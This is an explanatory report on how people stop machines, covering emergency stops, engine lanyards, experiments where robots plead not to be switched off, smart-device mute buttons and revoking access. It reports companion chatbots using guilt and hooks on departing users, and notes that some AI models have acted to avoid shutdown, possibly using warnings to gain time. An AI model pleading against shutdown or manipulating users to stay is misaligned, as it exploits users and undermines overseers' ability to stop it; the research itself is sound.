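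The same design gives a clearer click because the resistance drops more steeply once the button locks. The person can feel that the press has worked, but the click confirms only that the button has moved. Helander and Karwan write that a robot may be standing still because of an emergency stop, a pause, a malfunction, a condition in the program, or the end of the job. Even experienced operators, they say, have trouble telling why a robot has stopped and when they can safely approach it.

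### When people do not expect an emergency

In all the timed experiments, people knew they would have to stop the robot. In the 1987 pilot, 10 to 15 percent of the movements were faulty. Collins told his subjects that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and his timer started only after they had noticed the fault and decided to act. The groups were small, with nine to thirteen people, mostly young men. These experiments are good evidence about which arrangements are faster, but their absolute times are probably close to the best that people can do.

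*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes an unplanned emergency during workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while a team member kept a hand over each robot's emergency stop. In one session, someone replayed a recorded movement on the wrong robot. The arm began moving strangely near a dancer who was leaning back on cushions, and the dancer drew in her arms and glanced at the woman with the button. About seven seconds later, the robot's arm turned and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The woman pressed the button two seconds after that.

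She was already watching the robot with her hand over the button, so she probably spent most of the nine seconds deciding whether the movement was wrong. Nine seconds is more than fifteen times Sugimoto's average for the whole response. Afterwards she said she had not been sure she had pressed the button properly, even though the robot froze with a loud clunk.

In another session, a robot arm touched a dancer's back. The person at the button looked distressed but did not press it. She explained that she had felt uncomfortable but trusted the dancer's skill, and had wondered whether her discomfort was a good enough reason to end the dance. The dancer later described the improvisation as one of the nicest moments with the robot, so pressing the button might well have been a false stop. These two incidents show that a trained person with a hand on the button may still have a difficult judgement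 to make, but they are too few to show how often people hesitate.

People stop a robot much more readily when discomfort is reason enough. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres a second. The participants clicked a mouse to stop it when any closer would feel uncomfortable. They stopped it at an average of 62 to 66 centimetres when its arms were down and about 98 centimetres when its arms were stretched out in front, measured between the centres of the robot and the chair.

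The robot's outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres forward, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 centimetres farther away than when its arms were down. Its hands came about 9 to 14 centimetres closer to them than its body had with its arms down, so people seem to have allowed for only part of its reach. Stopping distances also varied a good deal from person to person. The robot with outstretched arms would have had to stop 147 centimetres away to stay outside the stopping distance of 80 percent of people.

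The experiment measured preferences about distance, so it provides little evidence of how fast people would react to a fault. It suggests that people will stop a machine early when they are free to do so and nobody will ask them to justify it. Gao and colleagues' participants did not have to justify stopping, whereas the woman at the dance workshop had to consider whether she would spoil someone else's performance.

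Fear may not reliably prompt people to stop a machine either. *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 56 people sorted objects across a table from a simulated robot arm. Tripling the arm's speed raised their average fear from 1.18 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"). The ratings also fell as people completed more trials. The participants were not asked to stop the arm, and they knew it could not hurt them, so a real arm might frighten people more. But if familiarity reduces fear of real machines in the same way, regular users will get less warning from fear than newcomers will.

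### Controls that stop the machine when the user lets go

A release-to-stop control avoids part of this problem because the user doesn't have to reach for anything. The simplest kind is a button that the user holds down to keep the machine moving, but a startled person may clench the hand instead of letting go. A three-position enabling switch lets the machine move only while the user holds the switch in its middle position, so either letting go or squeezing harder stops the machine. The switch doesn't protect a user who keeps it in that position while looking away.

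Fukaya mounted a stop button on a robot's arm and had four young people keep a hand on it, expecting that the arm would push the button in when it moved towards the hand. They responded slightly faster than with a button held in the hand, but no faster when the arm moved towards them than when it moved away. The movement itself was therefore not pressing the button, and they were still feeling the arm move and then pressing with a finger. Holding a hand in the air firmly enough for the arm's movement to press the button was too difficult, so they rested it on the robot, and even this was tiring.

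A treadmill key and a boat lanyard require less of the user. The runner clips a cord to their clothes, and if they fall back, the cord pulls the key out and the belt stops. A boat's engine cut-off switch works similarly, usually with a coiled cord from the driver to the switch. If the driver falls overboard, the cord pulls free and the engine stops. This matters because a typical propeller can strike a person in the water 160 times in a second, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Engine Cut-Off Switch*.

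In an accident, the lanyard stops the engine without the driver having to notice the danger, make a decision or reach for a control. But the driver has to put it on before every trip, when nothing is wrong. An ordinary motorboat's engine will usually run with the cord plugged into the switch but not attached to anyone.

Most American manufacturers had fitted these switches voluntarily for decades before a 2018 law required them on new boats. Since 1 April 2021, drivers of boats under 26 feet (about 8 metres) have had to use the switch at higher speeds. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Engine Cut Off Switch FAQ* lists exceptions, including boats steered from an enclosed cabin and older boats whose previous owner removed the switch.

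JSI's *2025 Life Jacket Wear Rate Observation Study* (2026) reports how many motorboat drivers use the switch. Observers watched boats through binoculars from the shore on summer weekends. Among drivers whose use they could determine, 6.7 percent were using the switch in 2021, followed by 3.9, 6.2, 5.1 and 4.8 percent over the next four years. JSI dates the rule to April 2022, but it took effect a year earlier, so all five counts come after it. Use stayed very low throughout, but without a count from before the rule, the study can't show whether the rule raised use at all.

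The counts have other limits. In 2025, observers could tell whether the driver was using the switch on only 45 percent of motorboats, and they could easily miss a wireless one. They also counted boats of all sizes and activities, including some that the rule didn't cover. But these problems would have to be enormous for the true figure to be a majority rather than 5 percent.

On personal watercraft, such as jet skis, 94 percent of drivers were using the switch in 2025. Riders fall off often enough to see why the switch matters, and many models will not start unless the lanyard is in place. Nearly every state also requires life jackets on personal watercraft, which gives riders somewhere to clip the lanyard. On other motorboats, only 4.2 percent of adults wore a life jacket, about the same as the share of drivers who used the switch. This suggests that many people on ordinary motorboats dislike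 wearing any safety equipment, so a better lanyard alone might not change much.

Only about one in twenty of the motorboat drivers JSI observed in 2025 wore an engine-stop lanyard, so lanyards would protect only that share even if they worked every time. A control that needed no preparation would protect about ten times as many drivers, even if it worked only half the time.

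## Experiments on people's reluctance to switch off a machine that objects

A user who has noticed trouble and has a hand on the button may still leave the machine running. The woman at the dance workshop did so for the dancer's sake. People also do so out of concern for the machine, especially if it talks and asks them not to switch it off. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces such appeals to the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet that prompted its owner to meet its needs.

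### Robots that asked to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a colour-guessing game, alongside the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. For eight minutes the robot suggested good moves to some participants and poor moves to others. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. The researchers had told participants on an instruction sheet that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

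The robot began to beg when participants were told over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. They did this by turning a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as they turned it. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Turning the dial took less than two seconds, so nearly all of the delay came before they moved it.

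The size of this effect is uncertain. Only eight people played with the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues urge "great care" with the results. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show how much the begging added to the time people took to switch it off. The clock also ran while the robot was talking, and some participants may just have been letting it finish.

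In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of a robot's plea not to be switched off separately from the effect of its manner. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In the social version, Nao joked, talked about itself, and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as it was. In the functional version, it noted the answer and moved on.

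The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this choice before. Nao cried out to about half of the participants, begging them not to switch it off and saying it was scared that it would not get light again.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, as did one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who switched off an objecting robot waited 10.0 seconds before trying, compared with 4.7 seconds for a silent one. This time, the clock started only after Nao had finished speaking. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) gives the sizes of the two groups that heard the objection, and Electronics360, an engineering news site, reports how many in each left the robot on.

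| Conversation, and what Nao did at the end | Left it on | Average wait among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Social, then objected | 5 of 21 | 6.2 s |
| Functional, then objected | 8 of 22 | 14.4 s |
| Social, then stayed silent | none | 5.1 s |
| Functional, then stayed silent | 1 | 4.3 s |

The objection made people wait reliably longer only after the functional conversation, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that people who had been dealing with a mere machine suddenly had to make sense of an emotional outburst, while the others were already used to Nao talking about its feelings. That may be right, but the 14.4-second average comes from at most 14 people, and the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a few very long waits could account for much of it. The type of conversation made no reliable difference to whether people left the robot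 on. The effect of the objection itself is much better supported.

The 14 people who left Nao on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether the conversation would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the outburst. A clearer label might have helped the two who were afraid of doing something wrong, but would not have helped the eight who felt sorry for the robot.

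Some people also struggled with the off button. Pressing it once made Nao give a status report, and only holding it down shut the robot off. The experimenter had explained this before the session, yet 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off needed more than one attempt, including eight who needed four to seven. Eleven people needed the experimenter's help. Without it, the button might have kept almost as many people from switching Nao off as the plea did.

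### When the instruction is to switch it off

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students beforehand to switch Nao off after finishing a task with it, whereas Horstmann's participants were free to choose. When the students were about to switch it off, Nao asked them not to and said that it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33 percent) did not switch it off at that point.

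The 33 percent is close to Horstmann's 30 percent, but it measures something different. The experimenter was behind a partition in the same room, and the 35 participants include people who called out that they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off would not harm it, and everyone eventually did. If 33 percent of Bartneck's participants had been inclined to refuse, it is almost impossible that all 38 would have switched the robot off. But they were alone with the robot and had nobody to ask. Much of the 33 percent may therefore be people who wanted someone to confirm the instruction, and a short reassurance was enough for them.

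Őrsi and colleagues had no group with a silent robot, so they cannot say how many people would have hesitated without an objection. They also found that people who felt more tension about the request were more likely to leave the robot on. But participants rated their tension afterwards, and one statement they rated was that they had found it hard to decide whether to listen to Nao or the experimenter. Hesitating could have caused the tension just as easily as the tension caused the hesitation.

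Some students had supervised the robot Nao, some had worked as its equal, and some had only talked with it. The share who left it on ranged from 29 to 36 percent across the three groups, which is not a reliable difference. The supervisors decided faster than the others when they switched it off and more slowly when they left it on.

People can sympathize with a robot and still follow firm instructions to hurt it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable, but all of them gave it the maximum shock.

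None of the participants faced an emergency. Leaving Nao on harmed nobody, so even slight discomfort was reason enough not to press the button. The same discomfort should matter very little when a robot arm is about to hit someone. The experiments therefore show that people hesitate over an ordinary shutdown, but not how many would hesitate while a machine was doing damage.

A plea could matter most when the signs of trouble are ambiguous. In the earlier example where a false stop does little harm, the user catches 75 percent of real trouble. Suppose that switching off a pleading machine makes her feel bad, and that she minds this as much as the false stop itself. She would then catch about 62 percent. The extra waiting matters less. If she took Horstmann's five additional seconds to switch off the agent that deletes two emails a second, she would lose about 11 more messages.

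### A power cut that looks like a death

People can find it unpleasant to switch off a machine even when it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm followed their movements as if it were interested. The experimenter then asked them to press the power switch to "prevent overheating", which made the shutdown sound good for the robot.

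For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described it negatively, mostly in words such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off. Only three of them described it negatively, and most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

Oberlender and Erel recommend designing the shutdown movement with care. This seems sensible for a routine shutdown, but an arm that folds itself up keeps moving after the user presses the button, which is the wrong behaviour if someone's hand is in the way. A gentle shutdown also may not make the next one easier. The students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more alive and more intelligent than the other students did, and Bartneck's participants took longest to switch off a robot that had seemed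 intelligent and friendly. Oberlender and Erel asked each student to switch the arm off only once, so they could not test whether a gentle shutdown affects the next one.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave and still has time to respond.

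The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user in six popular apps. It held 200 conversations in each app, exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers coded the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used guilt, a hook or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 percent in Chai to 59 percent in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to support its users' wellbeing, never did this, which brought the share across all six to 31 percent. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was much larger than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

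The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and send it a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

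| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 s | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 s | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 s | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 s | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 s | 70 |

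People stayed about six times as long after the hint as after the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" is closest to the increase in messages per person, from 0.23 to 3.6.

The plea kept people for the shortest time of the five and made many of them want to quit the app. The hint worked best and did not make people more eager to quit. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to stop using the plea but little reason to stop using the hint, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

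Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Guilt explained neither. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the lack of guilt to the short conversation, but Horstmann's participants spent only ten minutes with Nao, and eight of them still left it on because they felt sorry for it. A more likely reason is that Nao stood in front of them and said it was afraid of what would happen to it, whereas someone who leaves a chat can return to the same chatbot later.

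People who stayed in the conversation often still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In about 75 percent, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in about 43 percent, the person was polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

These people were paid participants who knew they could stay as long as they liked, so the times are a poor guide to how long someone would argue with a program that was doing harm. The studies also did not cover long relationships. With the hint, it made no difference whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen, but neither is much like months of daily use. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of 22 people who used a humanlike chatbot, found that they kept to their own limits even when the chatbot seemed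 to be pushing the conversation on.

### Whether a product should argue when told to stop

Some objections help the user. A person who stops a program may not know that a file is unsaved or that a bank transfer is half finished, and a warning helps them decide. Briggs and Scheutz go further and want robots that can question commands on ethical grounds. Most people would want a care robot to object if someone told it to switch off while it was lifting a patient.

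A plea such as Nao's only makes stopping feel worse and gives the user no information about what will happen to their work or to anyone nearby. The plea might be worth heeding if a shutdown could harm the machine, but in all three robot experiments a person was operating the robot out of the participant's sight.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test for language models that makes a similar distinction. It counts pleading, bargaining, attempts to delay and appeals to the user's guilt as resistance to shutdown. It counts helping to wrap up or hand over the work as acceptance, along with ordinary farewells, so by this standard a companion app could still say a warm goodbye.

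Even a useful warning does harm if the machine keeps running while the user reads it. An agent deleting two emails a second would delete ten more during a five-second read. A faulty agent may also be wrong about what is unsaved, and some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, so a warning could be a way of gaining time. It is safer for the control to halt the agent first and then display the warning, with an option to resume. The care robot holding a patient is an exception because stopping it is itself dangerous. It needs a stop that holds the patient safely in place and works without the user having to overcome the robot's objections first.

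## Studies of smart devices: telling that they are off and withdrawing access

A person who stops a lathe can watch it slow down, but someone who presses the mute button on a smart speaker has little evidence that the microphone is off, because nothing visibly moves. It is similarly hard to tell whether access has been withdrawn. A woman who removes her former partner from a door-lock app sees his name disappear from a list, but she can't see whether his phone still opens the door.

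### What a mute button does

A mute button can cut off a microphone in hardware or in software. With a hardware cut-off, pressing the button breaks the circuit that powers the microphone or carries its signal, so no sound reaches the processor, whatever program is running. With a software cut-off, pressing the button only sends a signal to the processor. The microphone keeps working, and a program ignores what it picks up. A programming error or an intruder could therefore undo the cut-off without anyone touching the button.

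A mute button that breaks the microphone's circuit looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, because in both cases a light comes on and the speaker stops answering. According to Boles Blogs' *The Dishonest Button*, some speakers show a red light while the microphone can still capture sound, whereas later models of Amazon's Echo physically break the circuit. To find out which kind they have, owners would need to open the case or trust the manufacturer.

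Indicator lights can have the same weakness. Most laptop cameras share a circuit with their light, so the two come on together, but on some models software controls the light. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, cite an attack on older Mac laptops that recorded video while the light stayed off.

### Whether people notice a camera's light

Portnoff and colleagues tested a webcam light that worked properly. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people do various tasks on a computer. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a video on a laptop, then took a test on paper in front of the laptop. During each part, the webcam recorded for 10 seconds and a blue light beside the lens came on.

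Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened, then showed them a list of possible events that included a light turning on. They also checked the recordings to see who had looked at the camera.

| Task | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked the light from the list | Looked at the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 46% | 54% | 63% |
| Essay | 25% | 36% | 41% |
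| Game | 25% | 45% | 56% |
| Video | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| All laptop tasks | 28% | 45% | 49% |
| Test on paper | 0% | 5% | 4% |

Results did not differ reliably among the four laptop tasks, which had only 20 to 28 people each. The drop for the paper test is much too large to be due to chance, although everyone did that test second. Everyone who looked at the camera during a laptop task did so within four seconds, so a longer recording might not have caught many more people.

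The experiment measured whether people notice a light they aren't expecting. Someone who wants to know whether the camera is on can look straight at the light, which is a much better test. But users may assume the camera has been off because they haven't noticed a light, which is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance the camera has been recording. If 45 percent of people would have noticed the light, not noticing it lowers the chance to about 0.55 percent. If only 5 percent would have noticed, the chance falls only to about 0.95 percent.

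Some people saw the light without taking it as a sign of recording. Of the 44 who picked the light from the list after the laptop task, 20 did not also pick "The webcam began recording", though some may have thought they could choose only one answer. In a separate survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 had seen their light come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them attributed it to normal behaviour or human error, and the other had a virus that demanded a ransom.

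The researchers then tried a stronger signal on 44 of 81 new participants. A large red camera symbol blinked in the middle of the screen, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. While watching a video, 93 percent of these participants noticed the symbol, while 41 percent of the group that had only the light noticed the light. During the paper test, 59 percent noticed the symbol and 5 percent noticed the light.

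Only 25 percent of the people who were shown the symbol during the video said that the webcam had been recording, compared with 38 percent of those who were shown only the light. That difference could be due to chance, but the symbol did not make the recording easier to understand. Some participants remembered only red arrows or shapes. Software displayed the symbol, so an intruder who controlled the whole computer could have switched it off.

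A cover over the lens avoids these problems. It blocks the picture whatever the software does, and anyone can see that it is closed. But the user has to put it back after each call. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59 percent of Americans cover their webcams by hand. In the paper's survey of 200 people, 61.5 percent sometimes forgot to put the cover back.

Do and colleagues designed a thin film that automatically covers a webcam's lens whenever the camera is not in use. Users don't have to remember to cover the lens, but they do have to trust an automatic mechanism. Twenty people who used webcam covers judged the film from a video, so the study can't show whether they would rely on it at home.

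### Why owners leave the mute button alone

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, interviewed 17 people who used smart speakers and 17 who didn't. The users also kept diaries. Eleven of the users knew about the mute button, but only two pressed it, and the one who pressed it more often did so to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Both doubted that it turned off the microphone. One pointed out that the only evidence was that the speaker stopped responding.

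Of the other six users, three had never heard of the button and three knew it existed but not how it worked. Two people came across it during the interview and thought it silenced the speaker's own voice, as the mute button on a television remote does. A few believed they could mute the speaker by telling it to mute itself. Such a command would have been an in-band stop and would have given them no better evidence that the microphone was off.

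Nine users said that if they wanted the speaker to stop listening, their first instinct would be to unplug it. One explained, "I understand how electricity works." Unplugging is a reliable hardware cut-off for a speaker that has no battery, but it is inconvenient. Even the mute button was too much trouble for four users, who said that having to walk over and press it defeated the purpose of a hands-free device. One user wanted to tell the speaker not to collect information for the next few hours, much like Herrmann's pause that ends by itself.

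Distrust explains only part of why people did not use the mute button. Many users trusted the company or thought nobody would care what they said at home, so they had little reason to mute the speaker. The people who distrusted speakers most had not bought one. Eight of the 17 non-users gave privacy or security as their main reason, so a study of owners alone would underestimate how common distrust is.

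### Controls whose effect people can see

In *Tangible Privacy*, Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 19 people who had never owned a Nest Cam security camera or an Amazon Echo Show, the two devices in the study. Both have a camera and a microphone. The researchers asked participants whether each device was on or off, had them turn it on or off, and asked how certain they were.

The participants were fairly sure when a device was on, but much less sure when it was off. Several described a stand-by state in which a device looks off but can still listen. They read the device's lights like traffic lights, with green for recording and red for stopped. On the Nest Cam, however, a red light did not mean that recording had stopped. If the light was off, the camera could be off, or its owner could have turned off the light in the settings. Google changed this in August 2019 so that some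 form of light shows whenever the camera is on.

All but two of the participants preferred more physical controls, such as a shutter over the lens or a real off switch. They feared that software could fail or be hacked, and they felt more in control of something they could operate by hand. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a control should be tangible, meaning that people can work it or perceive it by touch, and should leave no doubt about its effect. A sliding shutter meets both requirements, while an ordinary push button is tangible but may leave people unsure what it has done.

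Microphones are harder to block than cameras. The participants had few ideas beyond covering the microphone with a blanket or moving it away, and a blanket probably lets some sound through. Some mistook microphones for loudspeakers, and one concluded that the Nest Cam had no microphone because they couldn't see a hole for it. People also judged each device by its main function. Almost all were uncomfortable with a Nest Cam in a bedroom, but only three objected to an Echo Show there, although it also has a camera. A shutter could therefore reassure people about a device that is still recording sound.

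Sixteen of the 19 participants were aged 18 to 24, and most of the situations they discussed were hypothetical. The study is good evidence that off states confuse people who are new to a device, but it did not test whether people would use a shutter if they had one.

Visitors may have no controls they can use. *BlindSpot* (2025), which proposes a way for bystanders to signal that they don't want a camera to record their faces, notes that most current privacy controls still depend on the camera's owner to act for bystanders. Dependence on the owner also makes it hard to withdraw access in a shared home.

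### What revocation has to reach in a home

Suppose a couple share a home with a smart lock, a camera, a thermostat and a speaker, and one of them moves out. The one who stays has to close at least five routes:

1. **The shared account.** A new password keeps the other person from signing in, unless he can reset it through a recovery address or phone number that is still his.
2. **Phones that are already signed in.** Some apps leave a phone signed in after the password changes, until someone signs out every device.
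3. **Linked services.** A voice assistant or automation service may have its own permission to work the lock, which a new password doesn't necessarily cancel.
4. **Tokens.** A token is a piece of data that a server accepts in place of a password. Some servers check only whether it has expired, so it can keep working for a time after the user revokes it, a delay that matters even more with a fast AI agent.
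5. **Local controls.** Door codes, spare remotes and schedules stored in a device can work without the account.

One remaining way of accessing a device may be enough for the other person to get in, and this can happen even between people who have never met. The NZ Herald describes how Aaron Barden came home to find his Minnesota house at 25°C and discovered that the thermostat still had the previous owner's heating schedule. Another resident gets a notification when a door opens and assumed that the previous owner might be getting it too.

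WBUR (2019) describes a more dangerous case in Australia. A woman's former boyfriend stalked her for months and could allegedly use apps linked to her Land Rover to control its windows and stop the car remotely, which gave him a kill switch for it.

### Who holds the controls in a shared home

The person who sets up a home's devices often has more control over them than anyone else. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call this person the pilot and the others passengers. Their survey and interviews suggest this arrangement is common. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that the more technical members of a household had more access to its devices, knew more about what the others were doing, and could restrict their use.

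If the pilot moves out, the passenger may have no way to remove the pilot's access. Giving everyone full rights would solve this, but then either of them could presumably shut the other out first. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) reports that Samsung's SmartThings, a popular system, for a time let the main user give others only an administrator's account or no account at all.

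Zeng and Roesner built an app with finer controls and tested it for a month in seven households around Seattle. It could limit people by role, ask someone else's permission before a device responded, or block people from operating devices when they were away from home. The last setting looks useful after a separation, because it would cut off someone who had moved out even if nobody had removed their account. But only administrators could turn it on, add users or change the rules.

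Some of the households didn't need such controls because their members got on well. The extra options also made the app harder to use. Zeng and Roesner left out abusive relationships on purpose, so their study can't show how well the controls would work against someone determined to get round them. It does suggest that people who get on well have little reason to set limits that they might need later.

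In more recent homes, several apps can control the same devices. In the talk *Control in Context* (2026), about a study by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), one participant says that his wife can't change a routine he adds in the Tapo app. He can also see a history in the Nest app that Google Home doesn't show. Someone withdrawing access in such a home would have to check each app.

### When an abusive partner keeps access

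For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, such as social workers, lawyers and police officers. They found that abusers mostly used ordinary screens and settings. An abuser typically knew the password, could guess the answers to security questions, or legally owned the phone.

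Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the survivor's devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled the accounts, often through a family phone plan. One survivor asked the phone company to put her phone in her own name, but it refused because the account was her husband's. Abusers also gave children phones and used them to find out what was happening in the survivor's home. The survivor might not be allowed to take such a phone away, since the abuser had a legal right to contact the child.

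Abusers can also use the tools for revoking access against their victims. They changed passwords to lock victims out and set up two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. In one case, Facebook sent the code to a phone number the abuser held, so the victim could not reclaim her account. At least seven survivors said the abuser always got back in, whatever they did, even if they opened new accounts.

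Survivors also struggled to tell whether they had succeeded. Fifteen participants suspected that an abuser had put spyware on a phone, usually because he knew things he shouldn't have. Only three cases were confirmed, and none of the participants had used antivirus software or a similar tool to look for spyware. Professionals often advised survivors to buy a new device, but many could not afford one.

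These numbers don't show how common each problem is, because they count the people who mentioned it, and the professionals had together served hundreds of survivors. All the survivors in the study were women, and most had already left. The study is most useful as a list of the routes that a revocation tool needs to cover.

Apple's Safety Check, which came to iPhones in 2022, combines several ways to withdraw access. Its emergency option stops sharing with people and apps and helps the user change her password and sign her other devices out of iCloud, Apple's online storage. A slower option lets her review people and apps one at a time. But it can't transfer a phone contract out of an abuser's name, change who owns a smart lock's account, or take over a phone he gave to a child.

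Cutting off all access at once may also alert the abuser. A lawyer told Freed and colleagues about a client who put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would be more dangerous. For someone in her position, withdrawing access gradually may be safer, even though the abuser keeps some access for longer.

### Reviewing the apps linked to an account

People also grant access to companies and then forget about it. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 people whether they had ever let an outside app use data in their Google account. About half (52 percent) remembered doing so. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of apps linked to their account. Of the 95 in this group who had answered "no" or "unsure", 52 had at least one linked app.

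The 143 people with linked apps had a median of three each. The researchers showed each person up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third saw at least one app they could not remember authorising, and 49 percent saw at least one they had not known could access their account data. After seeing their apps, 43 percent wanted to remove at least one. People who had used an app in the past month were much more likely to want to keep it.

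Some participants thought they had already removed an app because they had deleted it from their phone, but it still had access to the account. This mistake is easy to make because the app's icon disappears and nothing on the phone suggests that the app still has access.

Four in five people with linked apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. After seeing the list, about half of the 214 said they would change their settings, but the researchers did not check whether they did. Participants may have wanted to look careful, so the true share was probably lower. But people willing to install the extension may have been less worried about access than most.

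Balash and colleagues suggest that access should expire when an app goes unused. An expiry date turns access off even if the user forgets about it. Google now lets people share some kinds of data just once, or for 30 or 180 days. According to its help pages, users can remove a linked app at any time, but the app's own policy determines how long it keeps data it has already received.

### What people accept as proof

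In the interviews about speakers and cameras, people most trusted controls whose effect they could check, such as a pulled plug or a closed shutter. Some of their other checks were much weaker. Three speaker users in Lau and colleagues' study took the list of recordings in the app as proof that the speaker recorded only their commands, but the list comes from the same company as the speaker. Two people in Ahmad and colleagues' study would have felt the device for warmth, which shows that it has power but not whether it is recording.

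With linked apps, some people relied on a familiar name instead. One participant in Balash and colleagues' study thought an app "must be okay since it partnered with Google", although an app can use Google accounts without a partnership. Nineteen participants asked for a record of when each app was last used or last read their data. Such a record could also show whether an app had accessed the account after the user removed it. The user would still have to trust Google to keep the record accurately, but it would give her more evidence than the app's absence from a list.

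## Surveys and tests of parental controls and AI off settings

People who choose an off setting have to anticipate problems, often for someone else. A parent who blocks a chatbot at night will probably be asleep when the block begins, and the child may know the phone better than the parent does.

### How many parents use controls

*Growing up online* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 parents of children aged 3 to 10 for Australia's online safety regulator. Among those whose child could use an internet-connected device at home, 77 percent said the device had at least one parental control.

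| Control | Parents who use it |
|---|---|
| Approving purchases in apps and games | 50% |
| Approving app downloads | 48% |
| Blocking some websites, apps or content | 42% |
| Keeping the child off the device without permission | 42% |
| Restricting whom the child can talk to | 35% |
| Limiting time on websites, apps or games | 34% |
| None | 20% |

A parent who only set a password on purchases counts toward the 77 percent, although the password doesn't limit what the child watches. Only about a third used a control that ends a session after a set time.

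Fewer parents of older children use controls. In spring 2026, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an American non-profit, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. Among families with a smartphone, 49 percent had parental controls on it and 68 percent had at least one rule about its use (FOSI, 2026).

The year before, FOSI's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reported an American survey in which the share using controls ranged from 51 percent on tablets to 35 percent on game consoles, with 47 percent on phones. The difference between the two surveys' phone figures isn't evidence of a rise, because the 2026 survey added Australian families. The differences between devices matter because a child who reaches the limit on one can pick up another. If these shares hold for families that own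 a tablet, a phone and a console, at most 35 percent of them have controls on all three.

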